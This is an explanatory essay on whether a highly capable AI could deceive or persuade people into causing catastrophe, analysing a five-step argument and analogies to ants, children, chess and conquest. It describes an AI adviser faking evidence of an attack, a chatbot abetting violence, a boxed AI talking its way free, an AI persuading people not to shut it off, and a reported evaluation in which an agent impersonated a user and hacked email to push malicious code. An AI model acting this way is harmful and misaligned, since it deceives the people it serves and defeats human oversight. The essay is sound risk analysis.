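# Could a capable AI deceive or persuade people into causing a catastrophe? The arguments and the analogies

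## The question and the argument in five steps

Conversational artificial intelligence (AI) systems can change what people believe and do. Most public worry about this concerns elections, advertising and fraud. A narrower debate is about whether an AI far more capable than any human could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death up to human extinction, just by communicating. Such a system would need no body or weapon, because the people it had persuaded or deceived would do the harm. *levels of superpersuasion*, an essay on how strong such influence could get, counts it among the few ways software without a body could start doing damage in the physical world, but adds that it may not be possible.

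Two invented cases show how different the harm could look.

A man who lives alone talks to a chatbot for several hours every night. He believes that the staff of a local hospital killed his mother. The chatbot tells him that he sees what others are too timid to see. When he first writes about revenge, it asks how he would feel afterwards. By spring it is helping him word the note he plans to leave, and one morning he goes to the hospital with a knife.

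A defence minister in a country with nuclear weapons has relied on an AI adviser for two years. It has found errors in her officials' budgets and predicted a coup abroad. One night it falsely reports that a neighbouring state will attack within hours, and it attaches supporting satellite pictures and intercepted messages. She has little time to check the report and little reason to, given the adviser's record, so she urges her prime minister to strike first.

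Unlike the man, who knows that he is going to kill people, the minister thinks she is saving them. She is acting on her conscience, so it does not stop her.

### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the word this way in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), so it covers a doctor who explains a test result as well as a swindler. They call the doctor's kind rational persuasion, in which the patient changes her mind only if the evidence holds up when she examines it. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, as the chatbot's flattery does with the lonely man. Deception, which they treat as a special case of manipulation, means deliberately causing a false belief.

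An adviser can deceive without saying anything false, by presenting the evidence on one side and leaving out the rest. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is an essay about a politician whose trusted AI turns him against a loyal human aide. Its writer suspects that much AI persuasion would be selective in this way, but doesn't argue the point at length.

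Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good reasons to give her. He might exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Some philosophers think these tactics all bypass reason, others point to trickery or pressure, and a few doubt that any definition will fit them all. People commonly call nagging manipulation, for instance, even though it is obvious and need not fool anybody. The exact definition matters less to the catastrophe argument than Irving's last tactic does, because a person who stops trusting her own judgement loses one way of catching later false claims.

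Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. An attempt to bypass someone's reason wrongs that person even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds, and they measure it against the interests of the person targeted. The catastrophe argument is also about outcomes, but most of the victims it describes never spoke to the AI.

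Coercion and payment are not forms of persuasion. Coercion narrows a person's choices by force or threat. For example, an AI that threatened to publish the minister's private letters unless she signed an order would be coercing her. Payment gives a person something they want in return for an act, and may not change what they believe. As *levels of superpersuasion* argues, intelligence alone cannot give anyone money or social status, and much human influence rests on such exchanges. An AI with a bank account could make them. A real plot would probably mix persuasion, coercion and payment, but the arguments about each need to stay separate, because showing that words are weak does not show that bribes are. Someone who answers a critic of persuasion by supposing that the AI has a fortune is defending a different claim.

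Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to support or commit violence for a cause or grievance. The British government's *Prevent duty toolkit for local authorities* defines it more narrowly, in terms of terrorism, and warns that there is no single path to it and that many factors, alone or together, can lead someone there. The term fits the man with the knife but not the minister, because she could start a war without any change in her values.

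### The five steps

The claim that talk could end in catastrophe is really several claims, and someone can accept one while rejecting the next.

1. Ability: an AI can move people more than the best human persuaders can.
2. Reach: it can talk to the right people.
3. Action: its influence extends to acts of mass harm, or to acts whose harm the person does not see.
4. Means: those people can cause a catastrophe.
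5. No correction: nobody stops it in time.

The argument is about an AI that persuades better than the best human, because humans have been persuading one another for as long as they have had language, some of them brilliantly, and the species has survived. If an AI only equalled the best of them, that record would count as evidence against the danger, though an AI that could hold a million conversations at once would already be something new. The comparison also means little without a specific task, since skill at shifting opinions about taxes by a few points may not carry over to getting a stranger to commit murder.

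The lonely man's case is weakest at the later steps. Reach is easy, since he opened the conversation himself, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that about a tenth of the world's population used the company's ChatGPT each week. Action is harder, because most people do not kill however lonely they are. The case fails almost completely on means, because a man with a knife can destroy several families, which is horrific but far below the scale at issue. He would matter to the argument only if he had a far deadlier weapon or if there were an enormous number of men like him.

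The minister's case is difficult at a different step. She has the means, or can talk directly to the person who does. Reach depends on whether governments let AI systems near such decisions, and they have begun to. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* cites the January 2026 announcement by the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. Action requires much less of her than of the man, since she only has to believe a report. The obstacle is correction, because a prime minister, generals, allied intelligence services and perhaps other AI systems would all have a chance to notice that something was wrong.

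The economist Bryan Caplan, whom *levels of superpersuasion* quotes, is confident that no intelligence could put together ten words that would make him kill himself. This is an objection to the action step, and a strong one if we imagine the AI as a hypnotist. It is weaker against the example of the minister's adviser, because nobody asks the minister to do anything she finds repugnant, and the adviser has had two years to earn her trust by being right. The essay on the misled politician goes further and rejects the picture of the AI as a salesman. It argues that trusting the system would usually be in the politician's interest, and that the open question is whether he would ever notice the one false claim. On that view, eloquence matters less than being useful and having some skill at faking evidence.

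Earlier writers on AI risk have also set out their arguments as a series of steps. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six premises to argue that power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review the philosophical arguments in *Artificial Intelligence* and report Carlsmith's estimate as above 10 per cent. They organise similar material into four questions: why an AI might seek power, how it might get it, why that could end in disaster, and why anyone would deploy such a system. They advise readers to treat these arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof. They also count the loss of humanity's autonomy or potential as a catastrophe, not only mass death.

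### Multiplying the steps, adding the routes

The argument needs all five steps to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of being true (an invented figure, like every other probability in this part), the chance of all five being true would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about one in six. Someone who accepted these figures would think each step more likely than not, but would have to conclude that the five are probably not all true.

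Multiplying the five figures is valid only if each is conditional on the earlier steps, so that the chance of reach assumes the ability exists, the chance of action assumes both, and so on. People often forget this, and it can change the answer a lot. For example, say there is a 50 per cent chance that AI systems will ever become far better than humans at general problem-solving. If they do, each step has a 90 per cent chance, and if they don't, each has a 50 per cent chance, with the steps independent of one another in either case. Each step then has a 70 per cent chance overall, and multiplying those five figures gives about 17 per cent. But the chance that all five steps hold is the average of 0.9 to the fifth power and 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 31 per cent. This is nearly twice as high because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

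One step can also make another less likely. An AI whose persuasive power was obvious would put governments on their guard, so greater ability might lower the chance that nobody steps in. Any argument of this kind can also be misused, because a sceptic can make almost any event look improbable by dividing the path to it into enough steps and giving each a cautious probability.

Each separate route to catastrophe raises the total probability. Suppose the lonely attacker has a 2 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the misled minister 10 per cent, and a slow takeover of a state through human allies 5 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 84 per cent, which leaves a 16 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Refuting the most lurid scenario, usually the lonely attacker, may therefore reduce the total very little.

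Routes are rarely independent, though. If no AI ever gets much better than people at persuasion, all three become less likely. However the routes are related, the total probability must lie between that of the most likely route (10 per cent here) and the sum of all three (17 per cent).

The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts along one route. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a disagreement about this between its writer and a friend. The friend held that power works something like an efficient market. When odd things start to happen, people notice, adapt and push back. The writer answered that an AI could back many human proxies, meaning people who seek power on its behalf, and put more effort into those who make progress. A thousand independent attempts, each with one chance in a thousand, give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. But the attempts stay independent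 only while the failures go unnoticed. One proxy who goes to a newspaper could ruin the chances of all the rest, so the friend's point about push-back is stronger than the essay allows. Although correction is the last step in the list, it also determines how many attempts the AI gets.

### Who would be directing it

The five steps leave out motive because the persuasion could come from more than one source. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in October 2025, Altman sorted most thinkers about AI safety into those who fear a bad person using AI and those who fear a misaligned AI that sets out to take over. He added that AI models could also take over by accident, a possibility that he finds scarier and that gets little attention.

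A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Bales and colleagues explain how this can happen without malice. Developers often train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, but the reward can fail to match what they want. For example, the developers of one program wanted it to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them. The worry about power rests on the idea that money, influence and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal, so a system with an odd goal might seek them too. If it could act only through conversation, it would have to get them through people.

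A malicious user already has the motive and needs only the tool. The obvious example is someone who wants an attack and uses an AI to find and persuade recruits. The essay on the misled politician describes a less obvious case, in which a foreign state tampers with a model's training so that the model secretly serves that state. The minister's AI adviser would then be doing what the foreign state wanted, and neither she nor the company that sold it to her would know.

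Sometimes nobody directs the persuasion. Burtell and Woodside (2023) observe in *Artificial Influence* that AI systems may persuade people even if nobody designed them to. A familiar example is a chatbot that goes along with a user's delusions. Altman said that this affected a very small share of ChatGPT's users, and that OpenAI had restricted the product because of it. He was more afraid that if the whole world talked to one model, which kept learning from the world, it could subtly convince everyone of something no one chose. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. Neither offered evidence, and a professor's difficulty in changing a student's mind over a term may be a poor guide to the effect of years of daily conversation with an AI.

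Deception has to be deliberate, so the word does not quite fit the undirected case. A chatbot that agrees with the lonely man only because its training favoured agreeable answers is manipulating him without deceiving him. An honest adviser that had misread the satellite pictures would not be deceiving the minister either, though the missiles would still be launched.

Direction matters most for reach and means. A system or a person with a plan can look for people who control something dangerous. An undirected chatbot reaches only the people who happen to use it, and hardly any of them will have access to a nuclear arsenal, so its victims are likely to be few and scattered. The exception is the kind of accident Altman described, where one error reaches many people at once, including some in government.

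### Where the debate comes from

The idea was in print decades before ChatGPT. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and novelist, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium sponsored by NASA. In it, he was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them and examining what they produced. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that the prisoner, over years of the prisoner's own time, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to lead to freedom. The prisoner does not plead or threaten, and the masters want the advice, so the prisoner is more like the minister's adviser than the lonely man's chatbot. However, the story ends with an escape, which falls short of mass death.

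Later writers turned the thought into role-playing games in which one person played the boxed AI and tried to talk a guard into opening the box. They also compared the gap in ability between AI and humans with other gaps, such as the one between humans and ants. For a long time, few people outside a small circle took much interest. Then, on 25 October 2023, Altman wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have some very strange results. He did not say which results he meant, or what he would count as superhuman. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

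If he meant ordinary persuasion on ordinary subjects, the forecast has held up well. *Import AI 462* (Clark, June 2026) describes four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems reliably beat expert human persuaders at changing people's views on policy issues and the amounts they might give to charity.

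## The comparison with ants

People who argue about advanced AI often compare humans with ants, and they use the comparison to support three quite different claims.

The best-known comparison with ants is about indifference. The physicist Stephen Hawking made it in 2015 while answering questions from the public on Reddit, and Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015) reproduces his answers. Hawking thought the real risk was competence, not malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project need not hate ants, but if an anthill is in the area to be flooded, it is "too bad for the ants". A very capable AI whose goals differ from ours might treat us the same way.

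Others take the comparison to mean that an AI could easily control us. Hawking also said that machines might one day exceed our intelligence by more than ours exceeds that of snails, and with a gap that large, it can seem obvious that the AI could steer us as we steer insects. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, argues without the ant comparison that once an agent is better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination, it can take control of the resources and institutions that matter.

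Sceptics draw the opposite lesson. Humans are far better than ants at solving problems in general, yet nobody has ever persuaded an ant to do anything. If such a large gap in capability does not let us persuade ants, it is hard to see why one would let an AI persuade us.

Hawking's example has little bearing on persuasion. The engineer can flood the anthill without any help from the ants. An AI that had to work through people would have to pay close attention to what they believed and wanted. Indifference could explain why the AI didn't mind people dying, but not how it caused their deaths.

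### Why people don't trade with ants

The most careful treatment of the sceptics' point comes from a separate debate about whether a powerful AI would trade with humans instead of killing them. Some people hope it would, and the usual reply is "we don't trade with ants". Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, asked why we don't.

Grace thinks ants could do useful work for us that we can't get by force. They could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue into cracks, chase other insects off crops or check the inside of a wall for smoke. They could also leave the kitchen, which would save everyone trouble. Destroying a colony yields only some dirt and a few crumbs. Grace therefore thinks it is broadly wrong to say, as most people probably would, that ants have nothing we want and that we could take it if they did.

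She also estimated what it would cost to pay ants to clean floors. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she allowed $5 to tempt them away from foraging. She guessed from the time meat ants take to strip a carcass that a colony can move about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour. Her figures are rough guesses based on other guesses, but the argument can hold even if they are far off, because ants have hardly any advantage over people at cleaning floors and would be worth much more working inside a pipe.

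She argues that the deal fails because nobody can tell the ants about it. She allows that ants may also lack the necessary concepts, and that an ant may not have the memory or lasting identity to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. But she thinks very little language would be enough to start with, since even "go over there and we won't kill you" would benefit both sides. AI systems and humans already share a language, so they don't face the main obstacle to trading with ants.

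Grace doesn't conclude that people would be safe. Ants can do many things that humans can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that humans do, and we would then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* goes further, arguing that comparative advantage, the economic result that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, doesn't guarantee our safety. The weaker party's work may still be worth less than the land it lives on, and horses were still sent to glue factories once there were cars.

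The comparison with ants seems right as a warning about the long run. It has less force in the period when persuasion matters, because an AI that still needed human workers would have reason to make them offers. Once it had machines to replace them all, it would have no need to persuade anyone.

Grace does not discuss deception, but a shared language would make false offers possible as well as honest ones. Suppose the ants understood a householder who promised them honey in the garden if they left the house. The householder could make the same promise whether the honey was safe or poisoned. Ants that had learned to trust such promises would be easier to kill than ants that had never heard one. So the shared language answers the sceptics, but it creates new dangers as well as a chance to bargain.

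### Humans who work for ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow produced humans who did what ants wanted, as the ants understood it. The comparison is meant to explore whether people could usefully instruct an AI that outclassed them as much as they outclass ants. Such an AI would have options that no human could imagine, so no human can give an example of one. The ant comparison helps because readers can see the options that the ants are missing.

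The chapter consists largely of seven short memoirs by these imaginary humans. In the first, they build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters. They never study disease, because no ant could want them to, and when an infection arrives they carry on with their tasks while the colonies collapse. In the second, the humans can act more freely and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters across much of the land and release them next to the ants to have more to kill. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

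Later memoirs describe attempts to fix the arrangement. In one, humans may study whatever they like but may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but the ants cannot understand infectious disease and die of it. In another, humans may also act, but only in ways an ant could recognise. They can lead a sick ant away from the nest, but they cannot develop an antifungal drug. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences is trying to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and has decided that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light.

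Conitzer finds none of these arrangements fully satisfactory. A goal that stays within the ants' concepts either rules out most of the help humans could give or allows something like the anteater farms. If the humans look beyond those concepts, they end up deciding for themselves what is good for ants.

Two details in the chapter bear on persuasion, though that is not its subject. The humans who may only inform the ants know exactly what is killing them but cannot explain it to them. A far cleverer AI might likewise know a great deal that it could never use in conversation, because its listeners could not follow. Misleading someone is easier, since it requires only ideas that the victim already has. Conitzer remarks in passing that humans who were allowed to redirect ants might steer them towards anteaters to enjoy rescuing them. They would use the same nudges that they use for honest guidance.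 An ant with no concept of an anteater farm can still walk into danger, and it could never complain about the farm. A wide gap in intelligence would therefore limit an AI's ability to fool us much less than its ability to teach us, and it would make correction less likely.

Writers disagree about whether the gap between AI and humans will ever be that wide. *Why do people think humans are stupid* suggests that the typical human is closer to the best mind realistically possible than to a honeybee. People seem able to learn almost anything, and they can use pen and paper when an idea is too big to hold in the head. If so, someone could at least explain to a deceived minister how the trick worked. Conitzer doubts that humans are near the top, given how recently they appeared on Earth, and points out that physicists still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. Scientific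 American's *The Erosion of Reality* treats the question as unanswerable for now, and its writer worries more about "comparatively dumb AIs" that distort people's relationship with facts. Ant biology gives that worry some support.

### How people steer ants

People can't talk to ants, but they often get ants to do things, most commonly with poison bait. *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment* (Zanola, Czaczkes and Josens, 2024) explains why bait has largely replaced spraying against the Argentine ant, an invasive pest. Sprays have little effect on the queens and young inside the nest. With bait, the pest controller doesn't have to find the nest, because the workers carry the poisoned sugar home and share it with the colony, including the queens. *Palatability of insecticides and protein in sugar solutions to Argentine ants* notes that the poison has to act slowly so that the workers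 have time to pass it on to the queen.

Exploiting another creature takes less shared understanding than trading with it. A pest controller who knows that ants like sugar can use it to poison them without any language, and the ants only have to be hungry. To make the kind of bargain Grace describes, they would have to understand an offer, remember it and keep their side.

The ants have some defence against poisoned bait, though. Zanola and colleagues first checked that the ants could not taste boric acid in sugar water. About 98 per cent of those that touched the mixture drank it, much the same as for plain sugar water, whereas only 16 per cent accepted sugar water with bitter quinine. The researchers then set up two feeding trails off one main trail, waited until both were equally busy, and switched one to the boric acid mixture. Traffic on the poisoned trail fell by 43 per cent after three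 hours and by about 80 per cent after six, while the plain sugar trail, some seven metres away, stayed busy. In the laboratory nearly all the ants were still alive six hours after a poisoned meal, so deaths could not explain the drop. The ants had stopped going there, and over the following days they also thinned out on the nearest stretch of the main trail.

Around two-thirds of attempts to eradicate invasive ants fail, and Zanola and colleagues think this avoidance is an important reason. Ants presumably don't know what boric acid is, but a target that can't understand a trick can still learn to avoid the place where it gets hurt. This weakens the idea that a wide gap in ability makes control easy. But the colony has time to learn only because the poison is slow and the first losses are small. A false warning of a nuclear attack might cause a catastrophe the first time it works, before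 people could learn from it.

People can also deceive ants without using food. *Robotic communication with ants* describes a robot used to study how one ant leads another along a route, and places such robots in a long history of lures that includes decoy ducks and the artificial flies Macedonian anglers used 1,800 years ago. Biologists have also used scent to start raids. Regnier and Wilson (1971), in *Chemical communication and 'propaganda' in slave-maker ants*, studied species that raid other ants' nests and carry off the young, which grow up to work for their captors. They soaked ten of the raiders in ether to extract their scents, then painted a line of the liquid from the nest entrance to a spot about a metre away. Workers followed the line to its end and milled about. When the researchers put pieces of another colony there, the workers launched a full raid.

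### Manipulators no cleverer than their targets

The raiders do this better than the biologists. Regnier and Wilson found that in two of the species, each worker has an enlarged gland full of chemicals that ants treat as an alarm. In one species, the chemicals make up about a tenth of the worker's body weight. During a raid, the attackers spray them at the defenders. The smell attracts the raiders but scatters the defenders, who cannot help responding as if it were a real alarm that is exceptionally strong and lasting. Regnier and Wilson called the chemicals "propaganda substances". The two sides are close relatives, and nothing suggests that the raiders are cleverer than the defenders.

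Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide* reports research from November 2025 on young queens of two species that sneak into another ant's colony and spray the resident queen with a liquid. The resident queen's workers, who are her daughters, then kill her, and the intruder takes her place. Keizo Takasuka, one of the researchers, told ScienceAlert that the spray is probably formic acid, and that it hides the queen's scent under a repugnant one, so her daughters attack her as an enemy. After spraying, the intruder withdraws for a while, apparently because the workers would attack her too if they smelled any of it on her.

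This is the ant case closest to that of the defence minister and her AI adviser. The workers are still loyal, and they kill the one they normally protect because a signal they rely on has become false. Other parasites exploit the same reliance on signals. *Propaganda substances in the cuckoo ant Leptothorax kutteri* (Franks, Allies and Bourke, 1986) describes a queen whose secretions make the workers of a host colony attack one another. *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms* (Casacci, Barbero and colleagues, 2021) describes a parasite that fools its hosts by smell and sound so well that they rescue its young before their own.

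Some manipulators, such as fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps*, have no brain. Ants infected by these fungi leave the nest, climb a plant, bite into it and die in a place that helps the fungus spread its spores. This shows that a controller does not need intelligence. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because the fungus grows inside the ant's body and acts more like a drug than a message.

Natural selection produced these methods by trial and error over a vast number of generations, without any of the species working them out. Each successful case has a channel through which one party can affect the other, such as a taste or a smell, and a response in the target that the manipulator can exploit. A large capability gap is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Humans are far more capable than ants but fail in most of their campaigns to eradicate them, while a single parasitic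 queen with no such advantage can take over a whole colony.

Similarity to the target may help a deceiver more than superiority does. In a review of the chemical tricks of parasitic ants, Lenoir et al. (2001) suggest that parasites and hosts probably start out chemically similar, which would make it easier for the parasite to copy the colony's smell. Today's language models learned to write from a huge amount of human text, so in their use of language, which is what matters for conversation, they start out much closer to us than we are to ants.

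The gap still matters because it affects how fast a manipulator finds new methods. A parasitic queen inherits one trick and cannot change it if the hosts start to detect it, whereas a pest controller whose bait stops working can investigate why and try another. An AI in conversation with millions of people could try many approaches, keep the ones that worked, and adapt faster than any firm selling ant bait. This would succeed only if people have exploitable responses that text or speech can trigger.

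### Four questions to ask of any comparison

The ant cases suggest four things to check before drawing conclusions from any pairing of a stronger mind with a weaker one.

1. Is there a shared channel?
2. Does the stronger party understand the weaker?
3. Can the weaker party notice and resist?
4. Who made whom?

The comparison with ants understates the danger in one respect, because people have few ways to communicate with ants. A person can offer an ant sugar or a scent trail, but can't show it a forged report or make it a promise. An AI can do both with a human, in the human's own language.

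A deceiver can succeed with only a narrow understanding of its target. The pest controller needs to know what ants like to eat, and little else about them. As far as anyone can tell, the parasitic queen understands nothing, but natural selection has fitted her behaviour to her hosts as closely as if she did. An AI has the written record of how people argue, flatter and lie to one another, and it can observe how each listener replies.

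The comparison is most unfair to humans because it understates their ability to resist. Even ants resist more than the word "enslaved" suggests. *Enslaved ants* reviews laboratory studies in which captive workers killed up to two-thirds of the female brood they were tending for their captors. People can do much more, because they can tell one another about a trick, keep records, check a claim with somebody else and switch a machine off. But all of this depends on noticing that something is wrong, and the minister might not notice, just as the daughters who kill their mother do not.

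Ants had no part in making humans, whereas people build AI systems, choose how to train them and can test them before anyone relies on them. This is probably the biggest difference between the two cases, and it favours humans, although, as Conitzer's memoirs illustrate, makers can only ask for what they can conceive of. AI systems can also shape people. *Role of early experience in ant enslavement* describes slave-making queens that drive every adult out of a nest and keep only the brood, relying entirely on what the young ants learn as they grow up. People who had taken advice from AI systems since childhood would be partly shaped by those systems, and might find it harder to tell when the advice had gone wrong.

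## Comparisons with children, cats, chess players and conquerors

Comparing humans with children avoids the main weakness of comparing them with ants, because a child, unlike an ant, can understand a promise. The best-known person to make this comparison is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose work on neural networks led to today's AI. Other writers have used cats, chess and the Spanish conquest of Mexico as analogies, some to warn people about AI and some to reassure them.

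### Children and sweets

In August 2025 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that AI systems might one day control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with sweets. Egan's CNN report, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, says he was arguing against the idea that companies can keep humans dominant over "submissive" machines. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* adds that he asked his audience to imagine being in charge of a playground of three-year-olds and working for them. In this comparison, being the employers does not help the children. By November 2026 Hinton had changed therough comparison to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", according to Field's report of a Toronto lecture, *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Hinton added that the real difference in intelligence could be much greater.

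An adult has more ability and experience than a three-year-old, and also has the sweets. Hinton's argument depends on ability being what counts, but the role of the sweets suggests it isn't. A ten-year-old with a full bag of sweets could lead the same toddler round the playground, while a professor with none might fail to get her to put on her shoes. Bribery works only for someone who has something to give, and an AI in a chat window starts with nothing to bribe people with.

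Hinton could answer that the adult doesn't need to have any sweets and can say that there are some in the car, which the child can't check. An AI that gives good advice also has something that people want, and the defence minister's adviser had been giving good advice for two years.

Much of the child's weakness comes from inexperience. By the age of ten she will have been warned about strangers offering sweets from cars. Adults have dealt with salesmen, liars and politicians, though none has met a persuader far cleverer than any human. A three-year-old also lacks most adults' ability to weigh next year's toothache against a sweet today, or to ask why a stranger is being so generous. The comparison assumes that an AI would find equally large weaknesses in an adult's reasoning, which sceptics deny.

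Hinton made the point about persuasion more directly in October 2025 on the comedian Jon Stewart's podcast, which The Singju Post transcribed. Stewart asked why anyone should fear an AI they could unplug. Hinton replied that an AI much smarter than us would be much better at persuasion than any person, so it would persuade whoever was in charge of unplugging it not to do so. He added that someone who wanted to invade the US capital wouldn't have to go there and would only need to be good at persuasion. This example has the same problem as the one about sweets, because people who can send a crowd somewhere usually already have a large and loyal following.

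Hinton's proposed remedy also draws on a comparison with children. He thinks developers should try to build something like maternal instincts into AI, though he admits that he doesn't know how. His reason is that a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The brainless fungus that steers ants is another example.

Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the problem and that people should not give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. Boran (2026), a technology columnist, calls it a dated view of motherhood and asks for governance and accountability instead. She quotes Hinton's remark that you can fire an assistant but "can't fire your mother". Hinton meant this as a point in the idea's favor, but it is also a drawback when the concern is catastrophe, because people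 who could not dismiss an AI would lose one of their main ways to correct it.

### Cats and emus

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of a talk in which the software developer Maciej Cegłowski set out to "vaccinate" his audience against alarm about AI. He imagines Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking could devote his whole career to feline motivation and still not persuade the cat. Cegłowski chose Hawking because an AI on a server would have no body, at least at first, and so would also have to get what it wanted by talking. He then imagines Einstein, whom he describes as burly, trying the same with a cat of his own. Einstein could use force, but Cegłowski argues that force has nothing to do with intelligence and that the cat might do pretty well in the fight.

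One reply is that Einstein would win because a grown man can lift a cat. That may be true, but it concedes the point about persuasion, since an AI limited to words can't use physical force.

Cats, like ants, lack language, so Hawking could neither bargain with his cat nor lie to it about where the carrier was going. All an owner can do is put food in the carrier every day for a week and then shut the door, which is the same method as poison bait. The example also leaves out that Hawking would have asked somebody else to put the cat in the carrier. He got a great deal done through people who understood him and wanted to help. The worry about an AI without a body is that it would work through people in the same way, and the cat's stubbornness has no bearing on whether a person would agree to help.

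Cegłowski makes a better argument in the same passage, that an AI far more intelligent than us may be no more able to think like a human than we are to think like a cat. This would be a serious problem for a mind that had developed without contact with us, but today's language models learned from our writing. The argument could become stronger if later systems learned mostly from other sources.

Cegłowski's emu example is based on a real event in the 1930s, when Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to reduce the emu population to help struggling farmers. In his comic version, the birds avoided pitched battles, scattered and won the war.

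The emu story is about the means of killing rather than persuasion. It suggests that killing a scattered population is difficult even for an army far cleverer than its targets, which is a fair point against anyone who assumes that extinction would be easy. But the emus were only a nuisance, so the government could give up without serious consequences. Scattering is also a poor defence against the minister's adviser, which needs to mislead only a few people in one capital.

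### Chess with some of the pieces missing

People who fear advanced AI often use chess to explain how they can expect to lose without knowing how. In an online discussion marking ten years of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one commenter makes the standard argument that someone playing Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would have no idea which move he was going to make but would still expect him to win. This is a reasonable answer to people who demand to know exactly what an AI would say. Caplan can't think of ten words that would make him kill himself, but that doesn't show that an AI couldn't, since a chess beginner can't think of the moves that will beat him either.

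Sceptics can reply that a chess champion needs his pieces. A mediocre player might beat a champion who starts with only half of them, however far ahead the champion can see. An AI that is allowed to say only ten words to a stranger, or even 500, is limited in the same way. Intelligence helps a player choose among the available moves, but it doesn't help much if none of them wins.

A conversation can be more like the full board or the half-empty one, depending on who is talking to whom. The AI's pieces include time, knowledge of the listener, memory of earlier talks, the freedom to send pictures and documents, and access to other people the listener trusts. An AI limited to Caplan's ten words has almost none of these. The lonely man's chatbot has months of conversation to draw on, but its goal is very hard to achieve. The minister's adviser has most of its pieces and only needs her to believe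 a report. Unlike a chess player, the minister also doesn't know she has an opponent, which gives the adviser a further advantage.

Some AI systems can already do more than talk. Field reports a case that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described at the Toronto lectures. During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. To get past a human maintainer, the agent created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request. It also hacked the maintainer's email. Sceptics who imagine an AI that can only talk are therefore imagining one less capable than this agent. However, a disaster that depended on hacked email would not show what persuasion can do by itself.

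Chess is also a misleading comparison because outplaying the opponent wins the game, whereas a person who has been persuaded still has to act. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI systems can persuade people but thinks that turning this into real-world influence may be harder. Conversation may also have a skill ceiling, as noughts and crosses does, where the best player in the world can't beat a careful child.

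A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay about intelligence and power, objects that in chess one side's gain is always the other's loss, whereas most real dealings are repeated and can benefit both sides. The commenter adds that in some dealings the cleverer party doesn't have the advantage. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who has visibly committed to going straight will beat a brilliant opponent, whose best response is to swerve.

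The guard of a boxed AI could use the same trick by committing in advance not to treat anything the AI says as a reason to let it out. But such a commitment rules out good judgement along with bad. According to the comment, some Cold War strategists wanted to put nuclear weapons on automatic alert, with no human deciding whether to retaliate, so that the enemy would believe the threat. A deceiver could then set off a retaliatory strike with a convincing false alarm, without having to persuade the minister.

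### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The last comparison is with people who conquered other people. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that small groups with modest advantages have sometimes conquered large parts of the world, so an AI might not need overwhelming power to do the same. He says at the start that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, though he finds them suggestive.

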